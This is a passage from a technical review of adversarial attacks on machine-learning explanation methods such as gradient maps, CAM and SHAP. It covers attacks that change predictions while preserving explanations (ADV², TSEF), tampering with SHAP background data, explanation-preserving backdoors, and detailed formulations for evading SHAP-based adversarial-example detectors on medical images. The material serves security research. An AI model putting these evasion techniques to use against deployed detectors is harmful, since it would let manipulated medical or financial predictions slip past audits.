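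| Sharpness $\beta$ | Largest curvature | Path length | Limit on the change in the map | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.141 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.147 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 71 | 0.189 | 13.4 | 1.41 |

The theorem's limit is almost exact for a gently curved function but useless for a sharply curved one, because it exceeds 2, and two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than that. The extreme case is an ordinary ReLU network, whose surfaces of equal output are flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The curvature at those edges is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit there.

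The evidence that an attacker can reach a given map comes from the experiments, not the theorem. A large $\lambda_{\max}$ permits a large change, but the greatest curvature may lie off the attacker's path, or may turn the gradient in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. The theorem also covers only gradient maps and only inputs with exactly equal outputs. It does give a reason to expect maps to change less in smoother networks, which led Dombrowski and colleagues to propose smoothing as a defence.

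### A black-box attack in one step

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, dropped the need for gradients. Their attacker sees only the model's predictions and explanations, and builds the perturbation by blending in parts of another image:

1. Find the class with the second-highest probability for the original image.
2. From a collection of images of that class, take the one that the model classifies most confidently.
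3. Compute its attribution map and select a fraction of the pixel values with the highest positive attributions.
4. At those positions only, mix a share $\alpha$ of the second image into the original.

When $\alpha = 0.06$, a pixel with value 0.2 in the original and 0.8 in the second image becomes 0.236. The procedure does not enforce the original label, so the attacker relies on the blend being faint enough to preserve it. Unlike the earlier genetic algorithms, this attack needs no search once the attacker has the second image.

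Pesce and colleagues tested it on images from 500 ImageNet classes, with two models: ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They measured the sum of the absolute changes in the attributions as a percentage of the original total. Two maps of equal size with no overlap would score 200%. Doubling every attribution would score 100%, even though the ranking stayed the same. The table gives the percentage change from the attack and then from Gaussian noise, both at $\alpha = 0.06$. (DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over many references to approximate SHAP values.)

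| Model | Explanation method | 1% of features | 10% of features | 40% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradients | 34.0 / 30.3 | 61.3 / 52.2 | 74.4 / 63.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 21.8 / 25.1 | 57.5 / 54.2 | 84.9 / 71.4 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 17.8 / 21.8 | 52.8 / 49.9 | 79.5 / 66.0 |
| ViT-B16 | Gradients | 37.2 / 16.6 | 75.4 / 40.7 | 94.8 / 58.5 |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 23.8 / 8.2 | 62.4 / 25.1 | 90.7 / 42.4 |
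| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 45.4 / 21.6 | 109.3 / 56.3 | 144.3 / 82.1 |

The attack does much better than noise on the transformer. On ResNet-18 the difference is small, and noise does better for two of the three methods when the attacker changes few features, which is when the attack would be hardest to notice.

Comparing the attack with noise at equal $\alpha$ also favors the attack, because it changes the prediction more. With 10% of the features at $\alpha = 0.06$, the attack changed the model's confidence by 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points, and noise changed it by 0.5 to 0.9. When both change the confidence by roughly the same amount, the attack's advantage can disappear. For integrated gradients on ResNet-18, the attack changed the map by 57.5% and the confidence by 2.3 points, while stronger noise ($\alpha = 0.12$) changed them by 73.2% and 2.1 points. For DeepLIFT SHAP on the transformer,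 one setting of the attack changed the map by 54.2% and the confidence by 0.77 points, while noise at a higher $\alpha$ changed them by 73.6% and 0.75 points.

This doesn't prove that noise is the better attack, because the stronger noise may be easier to see. But Pesce and colleagues' figures support the claim that explanations are unstable more strongly than the claim that the attack works because of their choice of pixels. Some of their other results do support the design. On CIFAR-10, images from the second-most-likely class changed explanations at least as much as images from any other class.

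### Changing SHAP values on tabular data

A SHAP value depends on the model, the input, and the background data that stand in for absent features, and an attacker can tamper with any of the three. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes an attack in which Slack and colleagues tampered with the model. Estimating SHAP values involves querying the model on artificial mixtures of features, so the altered model detects these mixtures and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real people.

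Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, tampered with the background data. They tested the attack on XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, using a heart disease dataset and a financial dataset about apartments. Trees have no useful gradients, so the attack uses a genetic algorithm. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (2021) describes a closely related algorithm, which keeps a population of altered copies of the whole dataset and selects those whose explanations come closest to the attacker's goal.

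In the three-feature model, changing the reference removed all of the top feature's credit. In an example from *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), changing the background data reverses the whole ranking of features by absolute SHAP value. The model adds up four features, and the input is (1, 2, 3, 4). With a background of zeros, the SHAP values are also (1, 2, 3, 4). With a background drawn evenly from 0 to 10, they become roughly (−4, −3, −2, −1).

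Invented data might arouse suspicion, and later work made the tampering harder to spot. According to Baniecki and Biecek's survey, Laberge and colleagues selected a biased sample of real records with a distribution close to the full dataset's, and manipulated SHAP more effectively than the 2022 attack did. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that routine data preparation, such as grouping ages into bands, can also change which features look important.

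Attacks on background data leave the prediction unchanged because the attacker alters neither the model nor the input. The attacker does need control over how the explanation is computed. An auditor can prevent these attacks by supplying the background data, but the image attacks work even when the explanation method is run honestly.

Recent studies of perturbed tabular inputs often measure how explanations shift under attacks meant to change the label. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran five such attacks on classifiers of phishing addresses and network traffic and measured how far the SHAP values drifted. This drift is a side effect, so it doesn't show how far an attacker could move the SHAP values while keeping the label.

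### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that the explanation method works as intended and the attack shows that the network's sensitivities change abruptly. A gradient map gives the model's slopes at one input. After the perturbation, it gives the slopes at a slightly different input, and both maps are correct. For example, suppose a function returns the larger of two features. If a perturbation changes which feature is larger, an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

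Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests measure the wrong thing because inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of one example image, the model misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. They propose comparing explanations only between inputs that are close together and have similar logits for the predicted class. To produce such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

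Their test is looser than their definition. It allows a large difference in logits, so the main remaining requirement is that the label stays the same. The training loss, as printed, even penalises differences that are too small. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) applies a stricter rule to network traffic, counting a perturbed record only if the model gives it the same class with similar confidence. Its perturbations are random and affect only nine continuous measurements, such as traffic rate.

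But requiring similar outputs isn't enough to determine whether a fault lies in the model or the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the maps while keeping the whole output nearly constant, and the two-feature function's map can reverse without any change in output. A model can reach the same score in different ways, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it has.

Comparisons of explanation methods on the same network suggest that a map's vulnerability to attack depends on the method as well as the network. In Ghorbani and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients resisted attack better than plain gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a much larger difference for a modified version of integrated gradients. Its test uses PGD to change the map, with a penalty if the original label loses its lead, and shrinks any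 perturbation that still flips the label. On ImageNet, the modified method was on average about 90 times as stable as the next-best one. If the network were solely responsible, methods applied to it wouldn't differ this much. A stable method isn't necessarily accurate, though, since one that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing.

The second is the attacks on background data, which change the SHAP values without changing the model or the input. A fragile network therefore can't be the cause. The values change because they now compare the input with a different set of data.

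Much of the remaining disagreement is about how readers interpret these maps. The gradient map for the truck picture correctly shows that the score is most sensitive to small changes in the cloud. Most readers would take it to mean that the network used the cloud to recognise the truck, which doesn't follow. One way to test that interpretation is to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how far the score falls, which is the idea behind a common measure called fidelity. If the score for "trailer truck" hardly changes without the cloud, the map is accurate about sensitivity but misleading about what the network relied on. If the score falls sharply, the perturbation has changed how the network reaches its answer, and the explanation correctly reflects that change.

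## Can the prediction be changed while the explanation stays the same?

A white-box attacker can usually change an image classifier's prediction while keeping the explanation similar. Zhang and colleagues flipped the label of nearly every image they attacked, and their attribution maps stayed much closer to the clean ones than those from plain PGD. Results for time series are more mixed. The maps never stayed exactly the same, and how much the remaining difference matters depends on who or what is checking them.

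### ADV²: one perturbation for the label and the map

Zhang and colleagues call their two-term attack ADV². They tested its PGD version on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each classifier, they used 1,000 images that it labelled correctly, and every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. They ran ADV² separately against four explanation methods (gradients, CAM, Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, and RTS) and compared it with plain PGD.

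Distance in the table is the average absolute difference per pixel between the adversarial image's map and the clean image's map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanation method | Labels flipped by ADV² (ResNet / DenseNet) | ResNet distance, PGD | ResNet distance, ADV² | DenseNet distance, PGD | DenseNet distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 100% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
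| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mask search | 98% / 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

PGD flipped every label, and adding the explanation term barely lowered the attack's success rate. The classifiers were also nearly as confident in the wrong labels, with average probabilities of at least 0.98. Zhang and colleagues report that the distance fell by more than 60% for every method. The rounded figures give 95% for RTS on ResNet but only about 55% for gradient maps on DenseNet. In a smaller test on Grad-CAM, the distance also fell, from 0.22 for PGD to 0.07 for ADV².

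ADV² achieved an average intersection over union above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. On ResNet, it raised this overlap from 0.21 to 0.65 for the mask search and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS.

Gradient maps were the hardest to preserve. They had the lowest overlap scores and improved least over PGD, although their distances in the table look small. Plain PGD moves them by only 0.10, presumably because most pixels in a gradient map are close to zero with or without an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack needs the gradient to flip the label, so it is difficult to do that and leave the gradient intact. (They also prove a related limit for integrated gradients.)

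The number of values the attacker has to control may matter too. For these two networks, a CAM map is a 7 × 7 grid stretched over the image, so the attacker can use about 150,000 input values to set 49 numbers. A gradient map has about 50,000 numbers to set. But the order of difficulty varies with the attack, and the mask search seemed to resist the pixel-shifting version best.

### Skin cancer images

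Preserving the attribution map is more useful to an attacker when a person can't easily check the label, or when a program does the checking. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog labeled "teapot" can tell that the label is wrong without looking at the map. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly argues that the requirements for an adversarial example depend on the user's expertise and the purpose of the explanation, and that research on these attacks often overlooks both.

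Zhang and colleagues' medical test is closer to such a case. They attacked a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven diseases, which had come second in a 2018 competition and had a weighted accuracy of 82%. The distances from the clean maps were again much lower than PGD's:

| Explanation method | PGD | ADV² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAM | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mask search | 0.23 | 0.08 |
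| RTS | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The overlap scores were above 0.62 for every method. Zhang and colleagues report no rate of label changes for this test, and no dermatologists took part. The test therefore shows that the maps of medical images can stay similar under attack, but not that a doctor would accept the wrong diagnosis.

### Maps chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with randomly chosen target maps. If an attacker could only preserve the original map, the reason might be that the map responds little to the perturbation. Each target map was a rectangle or circle at a random position and angle, with a value of 1 inside and 0 outside. On ResNet, the attack still produced the target label for 99 to 100% of images.

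| Explanation method | Distance from the clean map | Distance from the random target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Mask search | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

These figures don't include the distance between the clean maps and the targets before the attack, but the triangle inequality gives a minimum. For CAM, that distance must have averaged at least 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, so the attack reduced it by more than 90%. For gradients, the minimum is only 0.06, which is less than the final distance of 0.10. The figures therefore don't establish that the attack brought gradient maps any closer to their targets, though the maps and targets do look similar in Zhang and colleagues' sample images.

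In a second test, the target was the explanation map of an unrelated, clean image. That image came from a third class, different from both the attacked image's true class and the wrong label the classifier gave it. The explanation resembled the target map, and all the labels flipped, as in the first test.

In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) call an attack "explanation-preserving" only if it keeps the original map. They call an attack "dual" if it changes both the prediction and the explanation. The first term has a wider sense here and covers both kinds.

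### The gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a classifier and its explanation method are only partly aligned, which they call the prediction-interpretation gap. Each method captures one aspect of how the network behaves, so an attacker only has to keep that aspect looking right. Gradients describe slopes at a single input, the mask search compares inputs with outputs without using the layers between them, and CAM uses a late layer but not the earlier steps that produced it. RTS relies on a second network, whose behaviour may differ from the classifier's. As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues note that images built against one method often fail against another.

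CAM shows how this can work. Apart from a constant factor, the values in a class's map add up to its logit, and the user normally sees only the map for the predicted class. Suppose the grid has just two cells:

| | Map for class A | Map for class B | Logits (A, B) | Label | Map the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | A | (3, 1) |
| Adversarial image | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 4) | B | (3, 1) |

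The label has changed, but the visible map hasn't. The CAM calculation is correct in both rows. The map shows where the evidence for the winning class is, but not what that evidence consists of or how the other classes scored. A user who could see the maps for both classes would notice the change.

The experiments therefore show that a familiar-looking map can accompany a wrong label, though the explanation may still be true despite the gap. In *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger trace the problem to the design of these methods, which explain an existing model from the outside. The explanation can thus diverge from the computation that produced the prediction, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

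An attacker who can tamper with the model can also plant a backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek describe one by Noppel and colleagues that makes a network mislabel any input containing a trigger pattern while still showing the explanation of the original input. Perturbation attacks are more worrying in one respect, because they work on an unaltered model.

### TSEF: time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat recording, and its attribution map has a value for each sensor at each time step. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler), which tries to produce both a wrong label and an attribution map that matches a reference explanation.

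They argue that adding an explanation term to PGD works less well here. A plausible explanation of a heartbeat highlights one short stretch, whereas an $L_\infty$ attack changes every value a little, and each of those changes can leak some attribution outside the stretch. For a series of $d$ values and a reference region $\Omega$, they prove that after one sign step towards the wrong label, the expected total of the absolute attributions outside the region is at least

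$$c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The proof assumes that a fixed share $\eta$ of the outside attributions respond to the step at an average rate of at least $\gamma$. Each of these ends up with an expected size of at least $\gamma\varepsilon - \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}L\varepsilon^2$, where $\beta$ limits its average size on clean inputs and $L$ limits the curvature. For budgets in a middle range, the two deductions remove at most half of $\gamma\varepsilon$, which gives $c = \eta\gamma/2$.

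The total attribution outside the reference region depends on the length of the series. If the region covers 50 values and each value outside it has an attribution of 0.01, the total is 3.1 for a heartbeat of 360 values, but about 101 for a movement recording of 10,200.

The theorem is weaker than it may look. Its main assumption is close to its conclusion, and its bound can't keep growing with $d$ if the explanation method scales every map to a fixed total. The theorem also covers only a single step of an attack that ignores the explanation, so it doesn't prove that an attack with a two-term objective must fail.

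TSEF restricts where and how the series can change:

1. It learns a mask $m$ that marks the stretches to alter. It looks for stretches whose removal brings the label and the map closer to their targets, with penalties that favour a few unbroken stretches over scattered points.
2. It converts those stretches into frequencies with a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ and multiplies each frequency by a weight $w$ between 0 and 2, scaled to fit the budget.
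3. It converts the result back, puts it into the rest of the series and repeats the process from the new series.

The second step gives

$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(m \odot x) \odot w\big) + (1 - m) \odot x$$

Changing a frequency alters a trend or rhythm across the whole stretch, which is meant to produce a compact explanation instead of scattered spots.

### How TSEF compares with PGD and ADV²

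Wang and colleagues used three synthetic datasets and three real ones. In the synthetic datasets, the class depends on a low-variance stretch (LowVar) or on rising and falling stretches in one channel (SeqComb-UV) or several (SeqComb-MV). The real datasets contain heartbeats (ECG), movement recordings from wearable sensors (PAM) and brain recordings (Epilepsy). The main classifier was a transformer, and the explanation methods were integrated gradients and two methods designed for time series, TimeX and TimeX++.

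The perturbation budget was a tenth of each series' range. As a share of the range, this is about three times the budget ADV² used for image pixels. Nobody tested whether a cardiologist would notice such a change.

For the synthetic datasets and ECG, the reference explanation was the stretch of the series known to determine the class. The table shows results for TimeX++. Each cell gives the share of series that received the target label, followed by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every point in the reference stretch has a higher attribution than every point outside it.

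| Dataset | PGD | ADV² | TSEF | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 85% / 0.26 | 80% / 0.62 | 85% / 0.85 | 1% / 0.79 |
| SeqComb-UV | 50% / 0.47 | 47% / 0.53 | 57% / 0.58 | 3% / 0.47 |
| SeqComb-MV | 75% / 0.48 | 74% / 0.63 | 79% / 0.66 | 9% / 0.45 |
| ECG | 95% / 0.64 | 94% / 0.71 | 95% / 0.71 | 9% / 0.64 |

TSEF did at least as well as the other attacks on both measures, but its lead over ADV² is large only on LowVar. On the other three datasets, PGD's maps matched the reference about as well as the maps of randomly perturbed series did, so by this measure PGD barely disturbed the explanation. TSEF's maps matched the reference better than both, but an auditor who compares them with the clean maps would count that improvement as a change.

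Integrated gradients was harder to manipulate. On SeqComb-MV, PGD scored 0.18, ADV² 0.28 and TSEF 0.33, so even the best attack produced a poor match.

The comparison may also favour TSEF by giving it more computation. TSEF ran for about 3,000 gradient steps (100 rounds of 30), while Wang and colleagues tuned PGD and ADV² with at most 300. Zhang and colleagues gave ADV² 800 to 1,200 steps on images. Some of TSEF's advantage still seems to come from its design. On SeqComb-MV with TimeX++, removing the mask lowered label success from 79% to 49%, and removing the frequency weights lowered it to 68%. Both changes also worsened the match with the reference.

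### The clean explanation as the target

An auditor rarely knows which part of a recording ought to matter, and might instead compare a new explanation with an earlier, trusted one. To test this, Wang and colleagues made the clean input's whole map the target:

| Dataset | PGD | ADV² | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 86% / 0.25 | 86% / 0.62 | 88% / 0.83 |
| PAM | 60% / 0.69 | 60% / 0.75 | 61% / 0.85 |
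| Epilepsy | 19% / 0.66 | 19% / 0.68 | 19% / 0.77 |

The TimeX++ scores were higher when only the top 10% of the clean map was the target. TSEF reached 0.88 on PAM and 0.91 on Epilepsy, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for ADV².

The Epilepsy result is much less alarming than its explanation score suggests. Wang and colleagues tried to make the model miss seizures in recordings, and about four out of five attacks failed. They report label success and explanation scores as separate averages, but not the share of inputs that met both targets. The high average explanation score could therefore come largely from series whose labels never changed. This isn't a concern for ADV² on images, where almost every label flipped.

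The two targets also conflict. On LowVar and SeqComb-MV, giving the label more weight raised the success rate but worsened the explanation. On SeqComb-MV, the explanation score fell by only about 0.01 as the weight rose a hundredfold.

### How similar is similar enough?

Zhang and colleagues describe ADV²'s maps as perceptually indistinguishable from the clean ones, based on their own inspection of sample images. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023), which reports a black-box attack on CAM, also relies on visual comparison and overlap scores. The best evidence on human judgement that Baniecki and Biecek cite is a study of a different task, in which Schneider and colleagues asked 140 people to decide whether a model had correctly judged the sentiment of film reviews. Manipulated explanations deceived many of them.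 But the experimenters altered those explanations directly, so the study doesn't measure how often people would miss an ADV² image.

The overlap threshold is lenient. Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible if its intersection over union with the clean map exceeds 0.5, a rule borrowed from object detection. Two regions of equal size reach 0.5 when they share two thirds of their area, so a map can pass while missing almost a third of what the clean map highlighted. The mask search scored 0.65 on ResNet, which for regions of equal size means that about a fifth is missing.

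Thresholding also discards differences in strength. For example, a four-pixel map of (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) could be altered to (0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4). A threshold of 0.5 selects the first two pixels in both maps, so their overlap is 1, the maximum. Yet the most important pixel has changed, and the average difference is 0.3, more than plain PGD caused for any method on ResNet. The precision-recall score can miss similar changes because it depends only on the order of the attributions and compares them with a yes-or-no reference.

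An average distance doesn't show how the difference is spread across the map. On a 224 × 224 map, a distance of 0.04 could mean that every pixel is slightly brighter or darker, which nobody would see, or that a 45 × 45 block has gone from black to white. Zhang and colleagues' root-mean-square distances help to tell these apart because they give more weight to large differences. For CAM on ResNet, the root-mean-square distance is 0.06 and the average is 0.05, which suggests faint shading over most of the map. For the mask search, the values are 0.16 and 0.09, so the difference is probably concentrated in fewer pixels.

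A program can use differences that a person would overlook. Gradients and CAM have no sampling noise, so anyone who had the clean image could detect a distance of 0.04 with certainty. Without the clean image, a detector must judge whether a map is unusual for its label, which depends on how much maps vary among ordinary images. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report that variation. If clean maps for a class typically differ from one another by 0.2, an extra 0.04 could be undetectable unless it follows a regular pattern that a detector can learn.

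## Would an attack that minimises changes in SHAP values defeat detectors that read them?

Such an attack would probably get past some detectors, but a short search of papers up to late 2026 found no test of one. Watson and Al Moubayed proposed it as future work in 2021, after building detectors that used SHAP values to tell PGD and C&W images from genuine ones. The closest published experiment targeted integrated gradients instead of SHAP. It weakened a detector considerably without making it useless, and a better-targeted attack might have weakened it further.

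### How attributions give an attack away

PGD and C&W limit the change in the features but not in the attributions, so an adversarial image can look normal but have an abnormal attribution map. A detector without a clean copy for comparison needs some property that separates the maps of adversarial images from those of ordinary ones.

One such property is the spread of the attributions. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used leave-one-out attributions, which measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls when a single pixel is set to zero. These values varied more from pixel to pixel on adversarial images, so the method flagged images where their interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, was too large.

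This simple version failed on images that the model misclassified with high confidence, which an attacker can produce by raising C&W's $\kappa$. ML-LOO therefore also computes attributions for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remain, and trains a logistic regression on all the spreads. With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, ML-LOO's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.995 against C&W and 0.999 against PGD. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

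A detector with a high AUC can still miss most adversarial images when few false alarms are allowed. On C&W images for CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet classifier, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 but caught only 7% of the adversarial images with false alarms held to 1% of clean images.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the neurons of the second-to-last layer instead of the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 such neurons and ten classes, which gives each image a "signature" of 640 SHAP values. A small network trained on these signatures reached an AUC of 0.966, and 0.965 on attacks left out of its training data.

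Fidel and colleagues left attacks on their detector to future work, saying they would be difficult because the computation of SHAP values isn't differentiable. I think this overstates the difficulty. In their CIFAR-10 network, only one linear layer and a softmax follow the neurons whose SHAP values the detector uses. A neuron's SHAP value for a logit is therefore its weight for that logit times the difference between its activation and its average activation, which an attacker can differentiate as easily as the logit itself.

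Detectors can also use pixel-level SHAP values. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) describes two off-the-shelf classifiers that separated clean from adversarial ImageNet images with 99.0 to 99.9% accuracy. But the attacks had a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

### Detecting attacks on X-rays and health records

Watson and Al Moubayed studied medical models because they expected people to attack them for money, for example through fraudulent billing. Their main classifier was a DenseNet-121 network that diagnosed an enlarged heart from chest X-rays with 82% accuracy. They attacked it with $L_\infty$ PGD and $L_2$ C&W, then used GradientSHAP to explain its predictions on the genuine and adversarial images. The important pixels clustered in the chest on genuine X-rays but were scattered across the image on adversarial ones.

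They trained four detectors on these SHAP values:

- SHAP-MLP, a small fully connected network, and SHAP-Conv, a convolutional network, learned from labelled examples of genuine and adversarial maps.
- SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. The autoencoders trained only on genuine maps, so they should reconstruct adversarial maps less accurately. A separate classifier then used the reconstruction error to decide whether the image was adversarial.

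The table shows detection accuracy on chest X-rays, with two existing methods for comparison. Half of the test images were genuine, so a detector that labelled every image genuine would score 50%.

| Detector | Trained and tested on PGD | Trained and tested on C&W | Trained on PGD, tested on C&W | Trained on C&W, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 99% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP-Conv | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
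| SHAP-AE | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP-VAE | 88% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 83% | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | 78% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The supervised detectors seem to have learned the traces of one particular attack. C&W made no attempt to hide from the detectors trained on PGD, and they still did little better than chance against it. An attack that deliberately changed the SHAP values less would presumably get past them too, at least until someone retrained them. SHAP-VAE is the harder target because its autoencoder models genuine maps and its accuracy barely depended on the attack. (It isn't entirely independent of the attack, since the classifier that reads the reconstruction error also needs adversarial examples.)

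An accuracy of 88% could also mean too many false alarms for a detector to be very useful in a hospital. If one X-ray in 1,000 were adversarial and SHAP-VAE were right about 88% of both adversarial and clean X-rays, it would raise about 136 false alarms for every attack it caught. X-rays showing an enlarged heart were also overrepresented among the autoencoder detectors' errors, making up 40% of the errors but only 29% of the dataset.

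Results on health records were much weaker. The classifier, RETAIN, is a network for sequences of hospital visits. It was used to predict death in the MIMIC-III dataset of intensive-care records and high blood pressure in Henan-Renmin, a Chinese dataset. The attack, LAVA, changes discrete entries in a record. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin.

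| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 77% | 81% |
| SHAP-AE | 65% | 53% |
| SHAP-VAE | 66% | 53% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% |

The autoencoders, which had generalised best on X-rays, performed close to chance on Henan-Renmin and worse than the older kernel density method on both datasets. Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the difficulty of detection partly to the LAVA attack, which uses saliency scores to avoid changes an expert would notice and which they say disturbs the SHAP values less. If so, an attack designed to keep SHAP values stable should be even harder to detect. But the data, classifier and attack all differed from those in the X-ray experiments, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the attack.

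### The proposal in two forms

Watson and Al Moubayed devote one sentence to the proposal, which includes trying the attack on their own detectors, and give no formula. For PGD, the natural reading is to add the SHAP distance to the loss, as ADV² does for other explanation methods:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell_{\text{pred}}(x') + \lambda \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x' \in [0,1]^n$$

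For C&W, the SHAP distance can replace the feature distance or join it:

$$\min_\delta\ \rho \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \delta)$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the literal proposal, and a positive $\rho$ keeps some of the original size term.

Both forms need the slope of the SHAP values. With GradientSHAP, the attacker can draw $K$ references $r_k$ and positions $\alpha_k$ and hold them fixed. Writing $z_k = r_k + \alpha_k(x - r_k)$ for the points at which the method evaluates the gradient, the slope is

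$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \mathbb{1}_{i=j}\, \frac{\partial f(z_k)}{\partial x_i} + \alpha_k (x_i - r_{k,i})\, \frac{\partial^2 f(z_k)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} \right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same feature and 0 otherwise. In a ReLU network, the attacker has to smooth the activations to make use of the second part, as Dombrowski and colleagues did when they attacked gradient maps on DenseNet-121.

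The SHAP distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean input, so an attack that starts there takes an ordinary first step towards the wrong label. The explanation term affects the steps only once the SHAP values have changed.

If the attack kept the SHAP distance small, it would also work against an autoencoder detector. Let $A$ be the autoencoder, and suppose that a change in its input changes its output by at most $L$ times as much. By the triangle inequality,

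$$\lVert \phi(x') - A(\phi(x')) \rVert \ \le\ \lVert \phi(x) - A(\phi(x)) \rVert + (1 + L)\, \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert$$

The left side is the reconstruction error of the adversarial map, and the first term on the right is the error of the clean map, so a small SHAP distance keeps the two errors close. The distance can't be zero, because completeness means the attributions must change when the score does. Nobody has measured whether the smallest achievable distance is small enough to fool SHAP-VAE.

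The attacker doesn't have to stay near the clean map, however. The detector accepts any map that the autoencoder reconstructs well, such as the map of a typical healthy patient. A more direct attack would penalise the reconstruction error itself whenever it exceeds the level $\tau$ at which the detector raises an alarm:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell_{\text{pred}}(x') + \lambda \max\big(\lVert \phi(x') - A(\phi(x')) \rVert_2^2 - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

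This gives the attacker more freedom, so a detector that survived the original proposal could still fail against it.

### Why the input needs a limit too

Minimising SHAP distance alone leads to large changes in unimportant features, as the three-feature model showed. If the third feature's weight were 0.05 instead of 0.5, that feature would have to change by 4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clipping to the valid range would prevent a change that large, but would still allow a black pixel to become white.

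The limit need not cost the attacker much. The table compares attacks on the same input, including one that minimises SHAP distance within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2:

| Attack | $\delta$ | Largest change to a feature | $L_2$ change in SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | (−0.229, 0.114, −0.057) | 0.229 | 0.472 |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.458 |
| SHAP distance, no budget | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.4) | 0.4 | 0.346 |
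| SHAP distance, budget 0.2 | (−0.15, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.374 |

Without a budget, each feature contributes 0.2 to the fall in the score. With the budget, the third can contribute only 0.1, so the first contributes 0.3. The SHAP values then change by 8% more than without a budget but 18% less than under PGD, which is a modest gain. This result for a linear model may not hold for a network, where the attacker can also change the gradients.

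### The closest published tests

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested the PGD form of the idea with integrated gradients in place of SHAP. Their detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits and the attributions change. It rejects the image if either change is unusual for a clean image.

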